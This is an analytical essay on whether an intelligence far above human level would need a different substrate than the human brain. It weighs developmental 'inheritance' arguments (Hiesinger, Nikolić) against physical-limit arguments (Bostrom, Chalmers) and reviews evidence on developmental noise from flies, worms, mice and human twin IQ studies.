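# Whether an intelligence far above human level would need a different substrate than the human brain

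## The question and its terms

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intelligence that far exceeds the best human minds across nearly all intellectual work. A mind's substrate is the physical material and devices that carry out its processing. Human minds run on living neurons, while most proposals for a superintelligence would use computer chips. This difference raises two questions, and answering yes to one would not settle the other. The first is whether a different substrate is enough to make a mind superior. The second is whether a different substrate is necessary, or whether a mind made of living neurons could also be superior.

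### Two views

The inheritance argument starts from the fact that people's abilities develop through a long course of growth and learning. People turn out differently partly because of developmental variability, which means differences that arise by chance during growth or learning, even with the same genes or the same design. The argument concerns human-like general AI, an artificial system whose general ability comes from an organisation and a course of development resembling a person's. It holds that such a system would have to develop much as a person does, that systems built to the same design would vary as people vary, and that the ablest would be about as able as the ablest people. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) describes the argument's conclusion, the position that human general intelligence is roughly the upper bound for machines. Peter Robin Hiesinger,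 a neurobiologist at the Free University of Berlin, holds something close to the first premise. In an interview on the podcast Brain Inspired, *BI 124 Peter Robin Hiesinger* (2022), he said that a human intelligence requires the whole growth process, down to the molecules. He also allowed that something more intelligent than a human in other ways is possible, so he does not hold the conclusion.

The other view starts from the brain's physical constraints. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) lists cell count, energy, communication speed, signalling frequency, memory capacity, component reliability, and input and output bandwidth. Other possible systems escape some or all of these constraints. A program can run faster on a faster computer, spread over more machines, and be copied along with everything it has learned. The philosopher Nick Bostrom concluded in *Five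 ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (The Conversation, 2014) that the ultimate limits of information processing in machines lie far above those of a biological cortex, however much it is enhanced.

### How far is "far above human level"?

In *The Singularity*, David Chalmers (2010) defined three levels of machine intelligence. AI is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The two views concern different levels. The inheritance argument denies that a human-like system would reach even AI+, while the second view expects AI++ from a system of some other kind. A human-like machine slightly more intelligent than anyone alive would refute the first claim but still be far below AI++.

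Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, according to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of a chapter of his book *Superintelligence*. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A collective superintelligence combines many smaller intellects and does best on work that can be split into parallel parts. A quality superintelligence can carry out tasks that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot.

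Chalmers stipulates that an increase in speed alone is not an increase in intelligence. A faithful copy of an ordinary person running a thousand times faster would be a speed superintelligence by Bostrom's definition, but only as intelligent as the original by Chalmers's. Since speed is one of the most obvious things a new substrate could offer, some of the disagreement about substrates is a disagreement about this definition.

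"Human level" also needs a definition. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) points out that any one person learns only a small subset of the fields that people have mastered, and that no individual can combine the abilities of many people. A machine that only equalled the best specialist in every field would therefore surpass any individual. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) place such a machine between human-level AI and superintelligence. They require a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and to finish in perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

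That bar is higher than the question requires. "Far above human level" means exceeding the best humans by a wide margin across nearly all intellectual tasks. A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays. A large company does not qualify either under Bostrom's earlier definition, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), because although it can do things that no employee can, it performs much worse than a single brain in many fields, such as holding a conversation.

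### If intelligence is not one scale

All these definitions assume that intelligences can be ranked. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) deny that anyone can do so on a single scale without arbitrary choices. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are many kinds of goals and environments, and nothing settles how much each should count, so similarly plausible weightings can give the same system very different scores. In humans, doing well on IQ puzzles may go along with a wider set of abilities, but nothing guarantees that it does so in a machine. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses "familiar intelligence" and expect AI to be "strange intelligence", superhuman in some areas and subhuman in others, with occasional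 errors that few people would make. They also expect people to keep some advantages for as long as AI's architecture differs from ours.

The Legg-Hutter score is a formal candidate for a single scale of intelligence. It measures an agent's average performance across all computable tasks, with more weight on simpler ones (those that a shorter program can describe). But weighting by simplicity is a choice of the sort that Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to. Genewein and colleagues, who base their definitions loosely on the score, also accept that any actual system's abilities may be uneven compared with a human's.

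The objection does not apply to a comparison that uses no weights. System A dominates system B if, on the same list of abilities, A is at least as good on every ability and better on at least one. Any scoring rule that gives every ability some positive weight will then put A ahead, so nobody has to agree on the weights. But many pairs cannot be ranked this way. If A is better at proofs and B at reading faces, neither dominates. Dominance is a strict partial order, as *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) proves for its method of comparing language models, provided the measurements come from the same context. Systems built alike are easier to rank. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) found that the ability profiles of the AI systems it examined had broadly the same shape and differed mainly in overall level. Humans and machines are harder to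 rank against each other because their profiles cross, with each better at some abilities.

One existing definition of superintelligence already works along these lines. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) requires, among other things, that a system beat groups of human experts in every tested family of tasks. For each family *F* the margin is

*m(F)* = (*q*<sub>A</sub> − *q*<sub>H</sub>) / *σ*,

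where *q*<sub>A</sub> and *q*<sub>H</sub> are the average quality of the system's work and the experts' work, and *σ* is the standard error of the difference. The system passes if *m* reaches a threshold such as 2 in every family. A high *m* means that the lead is unlikely to be a fluke. It does not mean that the lead is large, because *σ* shrinks as the number of tasks grows, and a small but steady lead over enough tasks will pass. "Far above" therefore needs a unit of its own, such as the number of experts and years it would take to match the system.

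Strict dominance is also too strict, because a single task at which people stayed better would rule it out. That is why the definition above includes the words "nearly all". Allowing exceptions brings back a little weighting, since someone has to judge that they are few, but this seems tolerable so long as they are few on any sensible list of tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a similar judgement when they grant that chess machines are narrower than people by almost any plausible metric. Anyone who rejects even this much weighting can follow Chalmers and ask about one capacity at a time, such as programming or scientific reasoning.

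### What "a different platform" can mean

Discussions of building a mind on a different platform conflate five things that can vary separately. The substrate is the material and the devices. The architecture is how the processing is organised into parts and how those parts are connected. The algorithm is the procedure the parts carry out, including the rule by which they learn. The course of development is the series of steps through which the system acquires its abilities, and the training data are what it learns from.

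Substrate and algorithm are easiest to separate in software. Genewein and colleagues note that an AI's code fully describes it, so the same AI can run on any sufficiently powerful digital computer. One chip can also run very different learning rules. Bostrom's 1998 paper contrasts backpropagation, which adjusts a network's connections according to the error in its output, with Hebbian learning. He calls backpropagation biologically unrealistic and considers Hebbian learning closer to the brain's own rule. Architecture can also carry over from one substrate to another. Jascha Achterberg, Danyal Akarca and colleagues built an artificial system as a very simplified model of a brain and put it under physical constraints. According to MRC CBU's *AI system self organises to develop features of brains of complex organisms* (2023), the system developed some of the characteristics and tactics of human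 brains. The model is too simple to tell us much about intelligence, but its brain-like features did not depend on living cells.

Hiesinger's main concern is development. In TechTalks' *What AI researchers can learn from the self-assembling brain* (2021), he describes the genome as an algorithm for growing a brain, with no wiring diagram in it. At each step some genes become active, and their products change which genes become active next, so the only way to get the result is to run the process. An artificial neural network, by contrast, starts with a fixed structure and random values, which training then adjusts. To separate development from data, he gives the example of a spider, which can weave a web without having learned how because growth put the information into its nervous system before it had any experience.

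Once these five are distinguished, the two views are compatible, because the inheritance argument is about architecture and development, while the second view is mostly about substrate. A human-like AI might stay at human level while a differently designed system on the same chips went far beyond it. Chalmers suggests something similar with his idea of an extendible method, which is a method of making intelligence that people can easily improve so that it yields more intelligent systems. Machine learning is probably such a method and ordinary reproduction is not obviously one, but the two differ in much more than their substrate.

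### What "need" can mean

The claim that superintelligence needs a different substrate could mean any of three things. The strongest version is that no arrangement of living neurons, whatever its size or origin, could even in principle be that intelligent. A weaker version is that such an arrangement could exist, but nobody could feasibly build it or keep it alive. The weakest is that living tissue could also reach superintelligence, but would take more time, money and effort than chips.

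Something possible in principle can be far from feasible. Bostrom's 2014 article mentions AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that would be superintelligent if it had enough computing power, but adds that the amount required is physically impossible. Hiesinger makes the same distinction about copying a brain. He says a scanner that recorded every molecule might do it in theory but is a pipe dream in practice.

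Bostrom's own claim about substrates fits none of the three readings. He holds that machines have a higher ceiling than any cortex, but the cortex's ceiling could still be far above human level. Chalmers comes closer to claiming that a different substrate is needed. He expects both slow biological processing and the brain's architecture to hold back any enhanced brain that keeps a biological core, and suspects that such brains would be at best a first stage. This is a judgement about what is likely, and it does not address the strongest reading.

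### Four examples

Brain emulation, a computer simulation of a brain detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour, changes the substrate and as little else as possible. The architecture, the procedures and the results of one person's upbringing all carry over. This makes it the cleanest test of whether changing the substrate is enough to raise intelligence. Chalmers doubts that it is, because past a certain point, emulating a brain more accurately does not make it more intelligent. He thinks that requires a further step, such as modifying the emulation.

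An enlarged living brain is the opposite case. It keeps the neurons, the learning rules and a human upbringing, but changes the size. If one ever reached far above human level, a different substrate would be necessary in the weakest sense at most. It is hard to predict how much of the architecture would stay human. Hiesinger gives the example of a mutation that makes a common metabolic enzyme five per cent more active. The mutation might have no effect in the heart or kidney but change which connections one type of neuron makes during development.

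Cultured neurons are living nerve cells that researchers grow in a dish and train on a task. They share the brain's material but little else, since they lack its layout and have no body or childhood. Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence expressly allows for one made of "cultured cortical tissue", which would have the same substrate as the human brain but differ from it in most other ways.

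A language model, a network that learns from very large amounts of text, is close to the reverse. Its chips, layout, learning rule and course of training are all unlike a person's, but people wrote most of what it learns from. In Chilson and Schwitzgebel's terms, it can be outwardly familiar, acting as we do, without being inwardly familiar, which would require the same mechanisms. It is also a poor test of substrate alone, because if it far exceeds people at something, the substrate is only one of four differences that could explain why.

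| Example | Human-like | Not human-like | What it could test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain emulated on chips | Architecture, algorithm, results of upbringing | Substrate | Whether a new substrate is enough |
| Enlarged living brain | Substrate, algorithm, upbringing, much of the architecture | Size, and the growth that produces it | Whether a new substrate is necessary |
| Cultured neurons trained on a task | Substrate, some of the cells' own learning rules | Architecture, development, training data | Whether a new substrate is necessary, for minds unlike ours |
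| Language model | Most of the training data, much outward behaviour | Substrate, architecture, algorithm, development | Whether a wholly different design is enough |

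## The argument that a human-like AI would stay at human level

The inheritance argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Human-like general intelligence can only come from human-like growth and learning.
2. Growth and learning of this kind produce individuals who vary as people do.
3. That variation stays within the human range.
4. So a human-like AI would not exceed human ability.

No single author seems to have argued for all four steps, so this section combines claims from different people. Two neuroscientists, Peter Robin Hiesinger and Danko Nikolić, come closest to premise 1, though neither accepts the conclusion. Hiesinger also said something like premise 2 on Brain Inspired, where he argued that each person's growth history is individual and makes them who they are. Experiments on fruit flies give this some support. Paris Brain Institute's *The stochastic aspect of brain development*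 reports that Bassem Hassan's team traced part of the flies' individuality to random events in brain development.

Premise 3 has no obvious defender. The closest claim is an objection Chalmers raises to his own argument for superintelligence, that humans might lie at a "limit point in intelligence space". This could mean that nothing can be more intelligent than we are, or only that there is no easy path from systems like us to more intelligent ones. Chalmers finds neither idea very plausible in advance. The inheritance argument needs only the second, since it is about systems like us.

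The conclusion follows from the premises, but it covers only human-like systems. How much that matters depends on how one reads premise 1. If growth is the only route to general intelligence of any kind, no other sort of machine could overtake us. If growth is required only for a specifically human kind of general intelligence, the argument does not apply to most AI.

### Turing's child machine

The idea of giving a thinking machine a childhood goes back at least to Alan Turing, who in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind instead of an adult's, and then educating it. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". He hoped there was so little mechanism that it would be easy to program, and he assumed that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating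 a human child.

Turing did not expect to get the child machine right the first time, so he proposed teaching one, seeing how well it learned, and then trying another. He compared this process to evolution but hoped it would be faster, because an experimenter can choose which changes to try. His plan therefore included a way of improving the machine, which the inheritance argument lacks.

Defenders of premise 1 accept the idea of a childhood but deny that the mind starts out as a blank notebook. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and not from clever learning. Animals start life with highly structured brains, and this structure lets them learn so fast.

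### The genome as a growth algorithm

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters, which takes two bits to record, so the whole genome holds a little under a gigabyte. That is too little to list the brain's connections. *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (2024) puts the shortfall at a factor of about a million. Some AI researchers have concluded that nearly everything in the brain must be learned. Hiesinger told TechTalks that this is a bad argument, because a growth process can produce much more information than it starts with.

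His favourite illustration is Rule 110, which anyone can draw on squared paper. Each row follows from the row above. A white square turns black if the square to its right is black, and a black square turns white only if both its neighbours are black. This rule can produce a pattern that never repeats. In the 1990s, a colleague of the physicist Stephen Wolfram proved that Rule 110 can carry out any computation that a computer can, given a suitable starting row. No general formula can therefore predict everything the pattern will do, so in general the way to find out is to draw it row by row.

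Hiesinger thinks that brains are like this. Nobody could predict an apple tree from an apple seed without having seen one grow, and he doubts that anyone could predict a brain from a genome. On Brain Inspired he described waves of activity that sweep through the developing brain and change its connections before any input arrives from outside. The process continues after birth. Certain input has to come at the right time for the brain to develop properly, and even in adults, cells must read out genes again to form long-term memories. There is no point at which the brain is complete and only then starts to learn. In Freie Universität Berlin's *Biology as Model* (2021), he offered "There is no shortcut!" as a hypothesis about reaching human intelligence.

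It seems to me<br>

that Rule 110 supports less than this. It shows that a simple rule can be unpredictable, not that the genome is, and Hiesinger himself says it is not a good model of brain development. Even if the genome is just as unpredictable, that only rules out one kind of shortcut, which is working out the grown brain without growing it. Someone who wants row 1,000 of Rule 110 may have to draw the other 999, but someone who just wants a complicated pattern can get one in many other ways. In the same way, there may be other routes to the abilities that a grown brain has.

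The hypothesis also doesn't specify a substrate. Rule 110 runs on a computer, and in principle a simulation of growth could too. The Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas argues that intelligence is substrate-independent, according to an interview published by MIT's Poggio Lab. He and Hiesinger could both be right if intelligence depends on the process rather than the material.

Hiesinger thinks every molecule would matter in a simulation, but he also describes experiments in which researchers kill half the cells in part of a fly's visual system early in development, and the finished system still turns out fine. Each remaining cell runs its own growth programme and fills the space. This suggests that, at least in flies, a good deal of the biological detail can change without much loss of function.

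Some researchers evolve artificial networks from a simulated genome. They let the genome set the network's connections, test the network on a task, and mutate the genome more if the network does badly. Adding a growth stage multiplies the computing needed by orders of magnitude, and Hiesinger said in 2022 that the results were never better than those of ordinary deep learning. He had also conceded to TechTalks that nobody had yet shown what such networks could do that deep learning could not. Zador thinks that squeezing a wiring diagram through a small genome, as biology does, could show engineers how to build artificial networks that learn quickly. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues worked on this kind of compression in artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024). If the approach succeeds, engineers could use the brain's method of compression without simulating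 how the brain grows.

### Learning rules that are themselves learned

Nikolić reaches premise 1 by another route. Nikolić (2014), in *Practopoiesis*, set out a theory of how living things adapt at several levels at once. Its basic unit is the "traverse", a process in which a system uses general knowledge, in contact with its surroundings, to produce something more specific. A thermostat has one traverse, because a fixed rule turns the temperature into an amount of heating. An artificial neural network has two, since a learning rule shapes the connections and the connections produce behaviour. Nikolić thinks that people and other animals have three:

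*π*<sub>G</sub> → *π*<sub>A</sub> → *π*<sub>N</sub> → *U*

Here *π*<sub>G</sub> stands for the learning rules in the genes. Over years of development, they build a second set of rules, *π*<sub>A</sub>, for fast adaptation. These adjust the network, *π*<sub>N</sub>, to the current situation, perhaps in less than a second, and the network acts on the surrounding world, *U*. Each level needs its own feedback from the environment, and what a system can learn at one level depends on the more general knowledge at the level below.

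On this theory, most of a person's knowledge lies in the fast learning rules. Recognising a car, for example, is a quick series of small acts of learning: that it might be a car, that it is a car, and that it is not my car. In a popular essay, also called *Practopoiesis* (2014), Nikolić assigned zero traverses to a book, one to an ordinary computer, two to an AI system and three to a human. He saw no reason why machines could not have three too.

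Nikolić (2015), in *Only T3-AI can reach human-level intelligence*, tried to prove that two levels are not enough. He gives the brain 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, the connections between neurons, each storing 4.6 bits, and infers that a brain with fixed knowledge could tell apart about 10<sup>15</sup> patterns. But a vocabulary of 15,000 words yields about 2 × 10<sup>18</sup> five-word sentences of the form adjective, noun, verb, adjective, noun. People can easily tell such sentences apart, so he concludes that the brain must have a further level that rapidly changes the network. He estimates that this level would give the brain 10<sup>12</sup> × 10<sup>10</sup> = 10<sup>22</sup> states. Without it, a brain would have to weigh 15 million kilograms to reach that number.

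The calculation works only if the brain keeps a separate template for every sentence. A memory of *n* bits can be in 2<sup>*n*</sup> states, so 61 bits are enough to give each of those sentences its own code. A network that represents the words separately and combines them does not need a template for each combination. Brains may well have three levels, but this argument does not show that a machine with two must fall short.

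Nikolić's practical proposal is the AI-Kindergarten (*AI-Kindergarten*, 2016). Evolution took millions of years to find good learning rules, and he wants to transfer them from our genome into a "machine genome". People would set the machines challenges in the right order and give quick feedback, and the machine genomes would evolve in response. He compares this to breeding dogs, but starting from bacteria instead of wolves.

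In the same essay, he claims that intelligence cannot bootstrap, and he compares an AI that makes itself ever more intelligent to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that an intelligence has to learn from its environment and cannot know what it will learn before learning it, so no new algorithm could remove the need to spend time learning.

This is a reasonable objection to a mind that improves by pure thought, but it doesn't set the limit at human level. A machine could learn from experiments and measurements that no person has made. In chess or mathematics, it could also check its own attempts against the rules. An AI raised in the kindergarten might level off near human ability, because people are its source of knowledge, but Nikolić does not seem to expect a limit there, since the project page, *AI-Kindergarten*, advertises a method for creating AI "of any adaptive complexity".

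### Why a copied process is hard to improve

The inheritance argument is most persuasive when it combines the unpredictability Hiesinger describes with Chalmers's idea of an extendible method, one that people can easily improve. Reproduction may not be extendible because, as Chalmers points out, better sex does not produce more intelligent children.

The New Atlantis (2009) reported him as saying in a talk that neither reproduction nor brain emulation is extendible. In a paper the next year, he wrote more carefully that reproduction is "not obviously extendible" and might become so through genetic engineering. He said much the same of emulation, but added that emulated brains might help people find another method, for instance by working on the problem at high speed or in large groups, or by showing researchers how thinking works.

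Suppose that premise 1 is true and engineers make a human-like AI by simulating human growth from a human genome. They would have a working mind but little idea how to make a better one. If Hiesinger is right, they could not calculate what a changed gene would do, so they would have to grow each altered version, educate it and see how it turned out. This difficulty is a reason why a human-like AI might stay at human level, whereas premise 3 is only an assertion that it would.

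This is more a reason to expect difficulty than a limit, though. Machine learning is similarly unpredictable, since nobody can work out from a training program everything the trained network will be able to do. People still improve networks by changing their size, the data or the learning rule and keeping what works. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so Chalmers thinks people could do it too, and faster. He acknowledges the possible reply that evolution needed luck, or a history too complex to repeat.

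Ordinary reproduction is hard to extend because each trial takes decades and parents can change few things about the process. A simulation of growth might also be that slow, but its makers could change it and run it again from the same starting point. Chalmers counts artificial evolution among the methods that are probably extendible.

### General ability without growth

Language models are the obvious test of premise 1, because they get their abilities from training alone, with no growth stage. In the 2021 interview at Freie Universität Berlin, the computer scientist Christoph Benzmüller listed five levels on the way to strong AI: solving problems, exploring the unknown, abstract thinking, self-reflection and social interaction. He placed the AI of the time at the first two. As of December 2026, language models hold conversations, write software and prove new theorems, so they have reached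 at least the third level, abstract thinking.

Hiesinger's doubts about generality rested partly on "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network trained on a new task loses its ability to do an old one. Language models largely avoided this by learning many subjects together from a huge mixture of text, far more than any child hears or reads. Turing's nearly blank notebook worked better than his critics might have expected, but he badly underestimated how much education it would need. Inborn structure seems to greatly reduce how much experience a learner needs, and a machine without it can make up for much of the difference with data.

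Nikolić's 2015 paper has held up less well, because in it he advised researchers to look beyond deep learning. He could reply that today's models do have a third traverse. Their connections stay fixed while people use them, but they adapt to examples and instructions within a conversation, which is a little like his fast adaptation. But they acquired this ability through ordinary training, without a machine genome or a kindergarten.

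Premise 1 can still be defended. Nikolić sides with the philosopher John Searle, who held that a computer can give the right answers without understanding them, and one could say that only a mind that has grown up really understands. But this defence is no longer about ability. Chalmers sets such worries aside by measuring intelligence entirely by behaviour, which is also the sensible measure for asking whether a machine can outdo people at intellectual work. Another defence is that the machine acquired the effects of growth from its data, because people with grown brains wrote most of the text. That may be so, but then any limit comes from what the machine learned, not how it developed.

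A defender could also point out that people still do some things better than AI, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel would expect. Some of these advantages may turn out to depend on growth. That would support a narrower premise about particular abilities, but it would not show that general ability needs a childhood.

### What "human-like" has to mean

Hiesinger's answer to these objections is that he was talking about a kind of intelligence rather than a level. He told TechTalks that "human-level intelligence" is a slightly nonsensical phrase, whereas "human intelligence" is clear because it is the kind we have. On the podcast he told his interviewer, Paul, that one can measure a level of chess but not a level of being Paul. His claim that there is no shortcut is about producing this particular kind of mind, so it cannot support a conclusion about levels. Since he doubts that there is a human level,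 he can hardly be cited as support for the view that AI would stay at it.

Zador also argues that so-called artificial general intelligence is not general at all, and that it is matched so tightly to human capacities that only a machine structured like a brain could achieve it. *Human ≠ AGI* agrees that humans are not general intelligences, and for that reason warns against using "general" and "human-level" as synonyms. A machine could have a very wide range of abilities without having the particular set that humans have.

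"Human-like" can mean at least three things, and the inheritance argument changes with each.

| Meaning of "human-like" | Premise 1 | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| As generally capable as a person | A factual claim, with current AI strong evidence against it | Important if true, but unsupported |
| Organised and developed as a person is | True by definition | Depends entirely on premises 2 and 3 |
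| Like a person in every respect, limits included | Plausible | True by definition |

The last meaning makes the argument's conclusion impossible to refute, but only by making it trivial. Suppose someone raises an artificial mind exactly as a child is raised, and at twenty it reasons far better than anyone alive. On this meaning it was never human-like, so it isn't a counterexample, and nothing else could be one either. Chalmers avoids a similar problem in his own argument that superintelligence will come unless some "defeater" prevents it. He counts disasters, lack of motivation and deliberate prevention as defeaters, but not everything that would stop superintelligence, because that would make his conclusion nearly trivial.

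Much of the argument's appeal comes from switching between these meanings of "human-like". Premise 1 sounds right when the term means having a human kind of mind, and the conclusion sounds important when it means being as capable as a human. Only the developmental meaning makes the conclusion neither trivial nor already doubtful. But with that meaning, premise 1 contributes nothing to the argument, and an AI that grew up as people do could still surpass everyone, unless something about the way such minds vary prevents it.

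## Chance differences between brains and between trained networks

Premise 2 claims that human-like growth and learning produce individuals who vary as much as people do. People differ partly because they have different genes, families and schools, but machines with the same design and training would differ only by chance. Their closest human counterparts are identical twins who grew up together. The premise therefore depends on how much such individuals can differ by chance alone.

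### How chance enters growth

Biologists call the randomness in growth that causes developmental variability "developmental noise". Some of it arises because a cell may hold only a few copies of a molecule, so whether two molecules meet at a given moment is partly luck. The psychologist Dorothy Bishop (2019), in a review of Kevin Mitchell's book *Innate*, points to random fluctuations in transcription, the step in which a cell copies a gene in order to use it. Cells also make mistakes when they copy their DNA before dividing. The behavioural geneticist Robert Plomin (2024) writes in *Nonshared environment* that identical twins differ by an average of five early mutations, most of which probably have no effect.

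Competition between neurons can turn small fluctuations into differences in wiring. In part of the fly's visual system, neighbouring young neurons inhibit one another. A neuron that gets slightly ahead by chance holds its neighbours back, which puts it further ahead, and the neurons end up sending their branches to different places. The outcome differs from fly to fly and even between the two sides of one brain.

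Behaviour may then widen the differences between brains. *Selective increases in inter-individual variability in response to environmental enrichment* proposes a feedback loop in which an animal's activity changes its brain, and the changed brain alters what the animal does next. On this account, two animals that start out almost alike can end up quite different.

### Flies with matched genes

Bassem Hassan's team in Paris tested whether chance differences in wiring affect behaviour. They put single fruit flies in an arena between two black stripes that a moat kept them from reaching. Each fly walks back and forth between the stripes for the whole test. Some flies keep to a narrow, straight path while others wander, and each fly keeps its own style. When the team retested the same flies on later days, the widths of their paths correlated at 0.74 to 0.77.

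Genes did not explain the differences. Flies from strains inbred for 20 generations varied as much as ordinary flies. The team also bred from the three pairs with the narrowest paths and the three with the widest, and the two sets of offspring walked alike.

A cluster of neurons that links the two halves of the visual system did explain a good part of these differences. The cluster's wiring was much more lopsided in some flies than in others. In 103 flies, more lopsided wiring went with a narrower path (*r* = −0.67), and the asymmetry accounted for about 45% of the variation in path width. The asymmetry also seems to be a cause of that variation. When the team silenced the neurons, the correlation vanished. When they blocked one eye of 20 wandering flies, which makes the visual input lopsided, the flies walked straighter.

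The experiment shows that chance during growth can give individuals lasting differences in how well they do a task, though walking towards a stripe requires far less than general intelligence. Chance can improve performance as well as worsen it, since the flies with the most lopsided wiring did best.

Chance occasionally changes the brain's layout. *Asymmetric activity of NetrinB controls laterality of the Drosophila brain* reports that in about 5 per cent of ordinary flies, a circuit that normally connects to one side of the brain connects to both. *Driver lines for studying associative learning in Drosophila* reports that, of over 6,000 fly brains imaged, one had two copies of a neuron that normally occurs once in each hemisphere.

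### Worms with identical genes

The worm *C. elegans* has so few neurons that researchers can map every connection in its brain. *Connectomes across development reveal principles of brain maturation* (Witvliet, Mulcahy and colleagues, 2021) maps these connections in eight genetically identical worms raised in the same conditions. About 43 per cent of the connections between cells in the adult brain did not appear in every worm.

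That figure overstates how different the brains were. The variable connections were weak, averaging 1.4 synapses each in adults against 6.6 for the stable ones, so they made up only 16 per cent of all synapses. The eight worms also ranged in age from newly hatched to adult, with only two adults, which makes it harder to separate chance from maturation. Nobody tested how the worms behaved, so it is unclear how much the variable connections matter.

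Connections from motor neurons varied much less than those from modulatory neurons, which release chemicals over a wide area and may not need precise targets. These were the least and most variable groups. Witvliet and colleagues suggest that the circuits that carry out movements need high fidelity. If so, growth can keep wiring fairly constant where it needs to be.

### Mice and fish raised alike

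Mice are closer to people, but the evidence from them is harder to interpret. In *Individual behavioral trajectories shape whole-brain connectivity in mice*, 38 inbred females lived together in one large enclosure for 12 weeks while radio tags recorded their movements. Over time, they differed more in how widely they roamed. Fifteen mice kept roaming widely and another fifteen gradually roamed less. The division into two types is partly artificial, because the researchers left out eight mice that fitted neither.

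These mice shared the same genes and enclosure but had different experiences. *What Is Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Good for?* describes an earlier experiment of this kind, in which roaming explained 20 per cent of the variation in how many new neurons the mice grew in the hippocampus, a region important for memory. The review attributes the mice's growing individuality to their "non-shared environment", the part that depends on what each animal does. Experiences may differ even from birth. In *Natural variations in maternal behavior shape anxiety and hippocampal neurogenesis in offspring*, differences in how inbred mothers cared for their pups correlated with differences in the pups' behaviour.

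A fish experiment that Plomin describes avoids most of these problems. The Amazon molly reproduces by cloning and needs no parental care, so researchers could raise each fish alone in an identical tank. The fish already differed in swimming speed on their first day, and those differences predicted their speeds ten weeks later. Conditions before birth may still have differed, but a mouse experiment makes that less likely as a general explanation. Researchers split mouse embryos to make identical twins, then implanted some pairs in one foster mother and others in two. Twins from separate wombs were as similar as twins from the same womb.

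### Identical twins and intelligence tests

Nobody can raise people in identical tanks, so the human evidence comes mainly from twins. Researchers usually divide the variation in test scores into three shares that add up to 1: *A* for genes, *C* for the environment that children in a family share, and *E* for everything else. Identical twins have the same genes and the same family, while fraternal twins share about half the genes that vary between people. On the simplest model, the correlations between twins are therefore

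*r*<sub>identical</sub> = *A* + *C* and *r*<sub>fraternal</sub> = ½*A* + *C*.

In *Nature, nurture and nonshared environment in cognitive development*, Plomin and Kawakami give average correlations for general cognitive ability from 34 older studies. They were 0.85 for 4,672 pairs of identical twins and 0.58 for 5,533 pairs of fraternal twins. Solving the equations gives *A* = 0.54, *C* = 0.31 and *E* = 0.15. On a test with a standard deviation of 15 points, a correlation of 0.85 means identical twins differ by about 7 points on average, compared with about 17 for two people picked at random.

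So with genes and family held constant, 15 per cent of the variation remained. The share rises with age, however. Plomin and Kawakami also worked out average shares for a range of specific abilities, such as reasoning, memory and processing speed:

| Age | Genes | Shared family environment | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | 37% | 40% | 22% |
| 7–11 | 60% | 13% | 27% |
| 12–17 | 57% | 12% | 31% |
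| 18–64 | 46% | 3% | 51% |
| 65 and over | 42% | 1% | 58% |

The figures for the youngest children rely partly on parents' reports, which probably make twins look more alike than they are. Tests of a single ability tend to be less reliable than a full intelligence test, so measurement error may account for more of their figures in the last column.

Plomin and Kawakami attribute 50 per cent of the variation in adults' general ability to genes, none to the shared family environment and 10 per cent to measurement error, which leaves 40 per cent unexplained. They also cite a heritability of about 60 per cent in adulthood, which would leave 30 per cent. The unexplained share corresponds to a standard deviation of about 8 to 9.5 IQ points, compared with 15 for the whole population. That is roughly how much adults would vary if they all had the same genes and the same upbringing.

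### Is the remainder developmental noise?

Psychologists have traditionally called *E* the nonshared environment, which suggests that it comes from things that happen to one twin and not the other. In *Developmental noise is an overlooked contributor to innate variation in psychological traits*, Mitchell (2022) argues that chance in development is another source of variation, besides genes and environment, and that it helps shape people's innate predispositions. Bishop explains the argument of Mitchell's book this way: identical twins can differ because of random influences very early in brain development, so there is no need to assume that they had systematically different experiences.

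The animal experiments make this plausible, and so does researchers' long failure to find the experiences responsible. Plomin reports that, after three decades of research, measurable events such as differences in how parents treat their children explain only 1 to 2 per cent of the variation in psychopathology. He considers biological noise a serious candidate for explaining much of the rest.

That failure is weaker evidence in the case of intelligence. According to Plomin and Kawakami, nobody has used either of two standard methods that could identify unshared experiences affecting adult ability. There could also be many such experiences, each with a tiny effect, and studies of a few large ones would miss them.

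Measurement error explains part of the difference between identical twins, since people do not get exactly the same score when they take a test twice. Retest correlations for intelligence tests exceed 0.90 over two weeks, so error should account for less than a tenth of the variation. In the older studies, where *E* is 0.15, that could be more than half of the remainder. *The Genetic and Environmental Origins of Learning Abilities and Disabilities* gives a similar average correlation for identical twins, 0.86, and notes that this is close to the tests' retest reliability. In adults, the remainder is too large for error to explain most of it.

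There is also some evidence that schooling affects IQ. PsyPost's *Major IQ differences in identical twins linked to schooling* describes Jared Horvath and Katie Fabricant's analysis of identical twins raised apart. Twins with similar schooling had IQ scores nearly as close as those of twins raised together, while twins with very different schooling could be as far apart as strangers. This shows that education can matter a great deal when it differs widely, but most twins who grow up together get much the same education, so it does little to explain why they differ.

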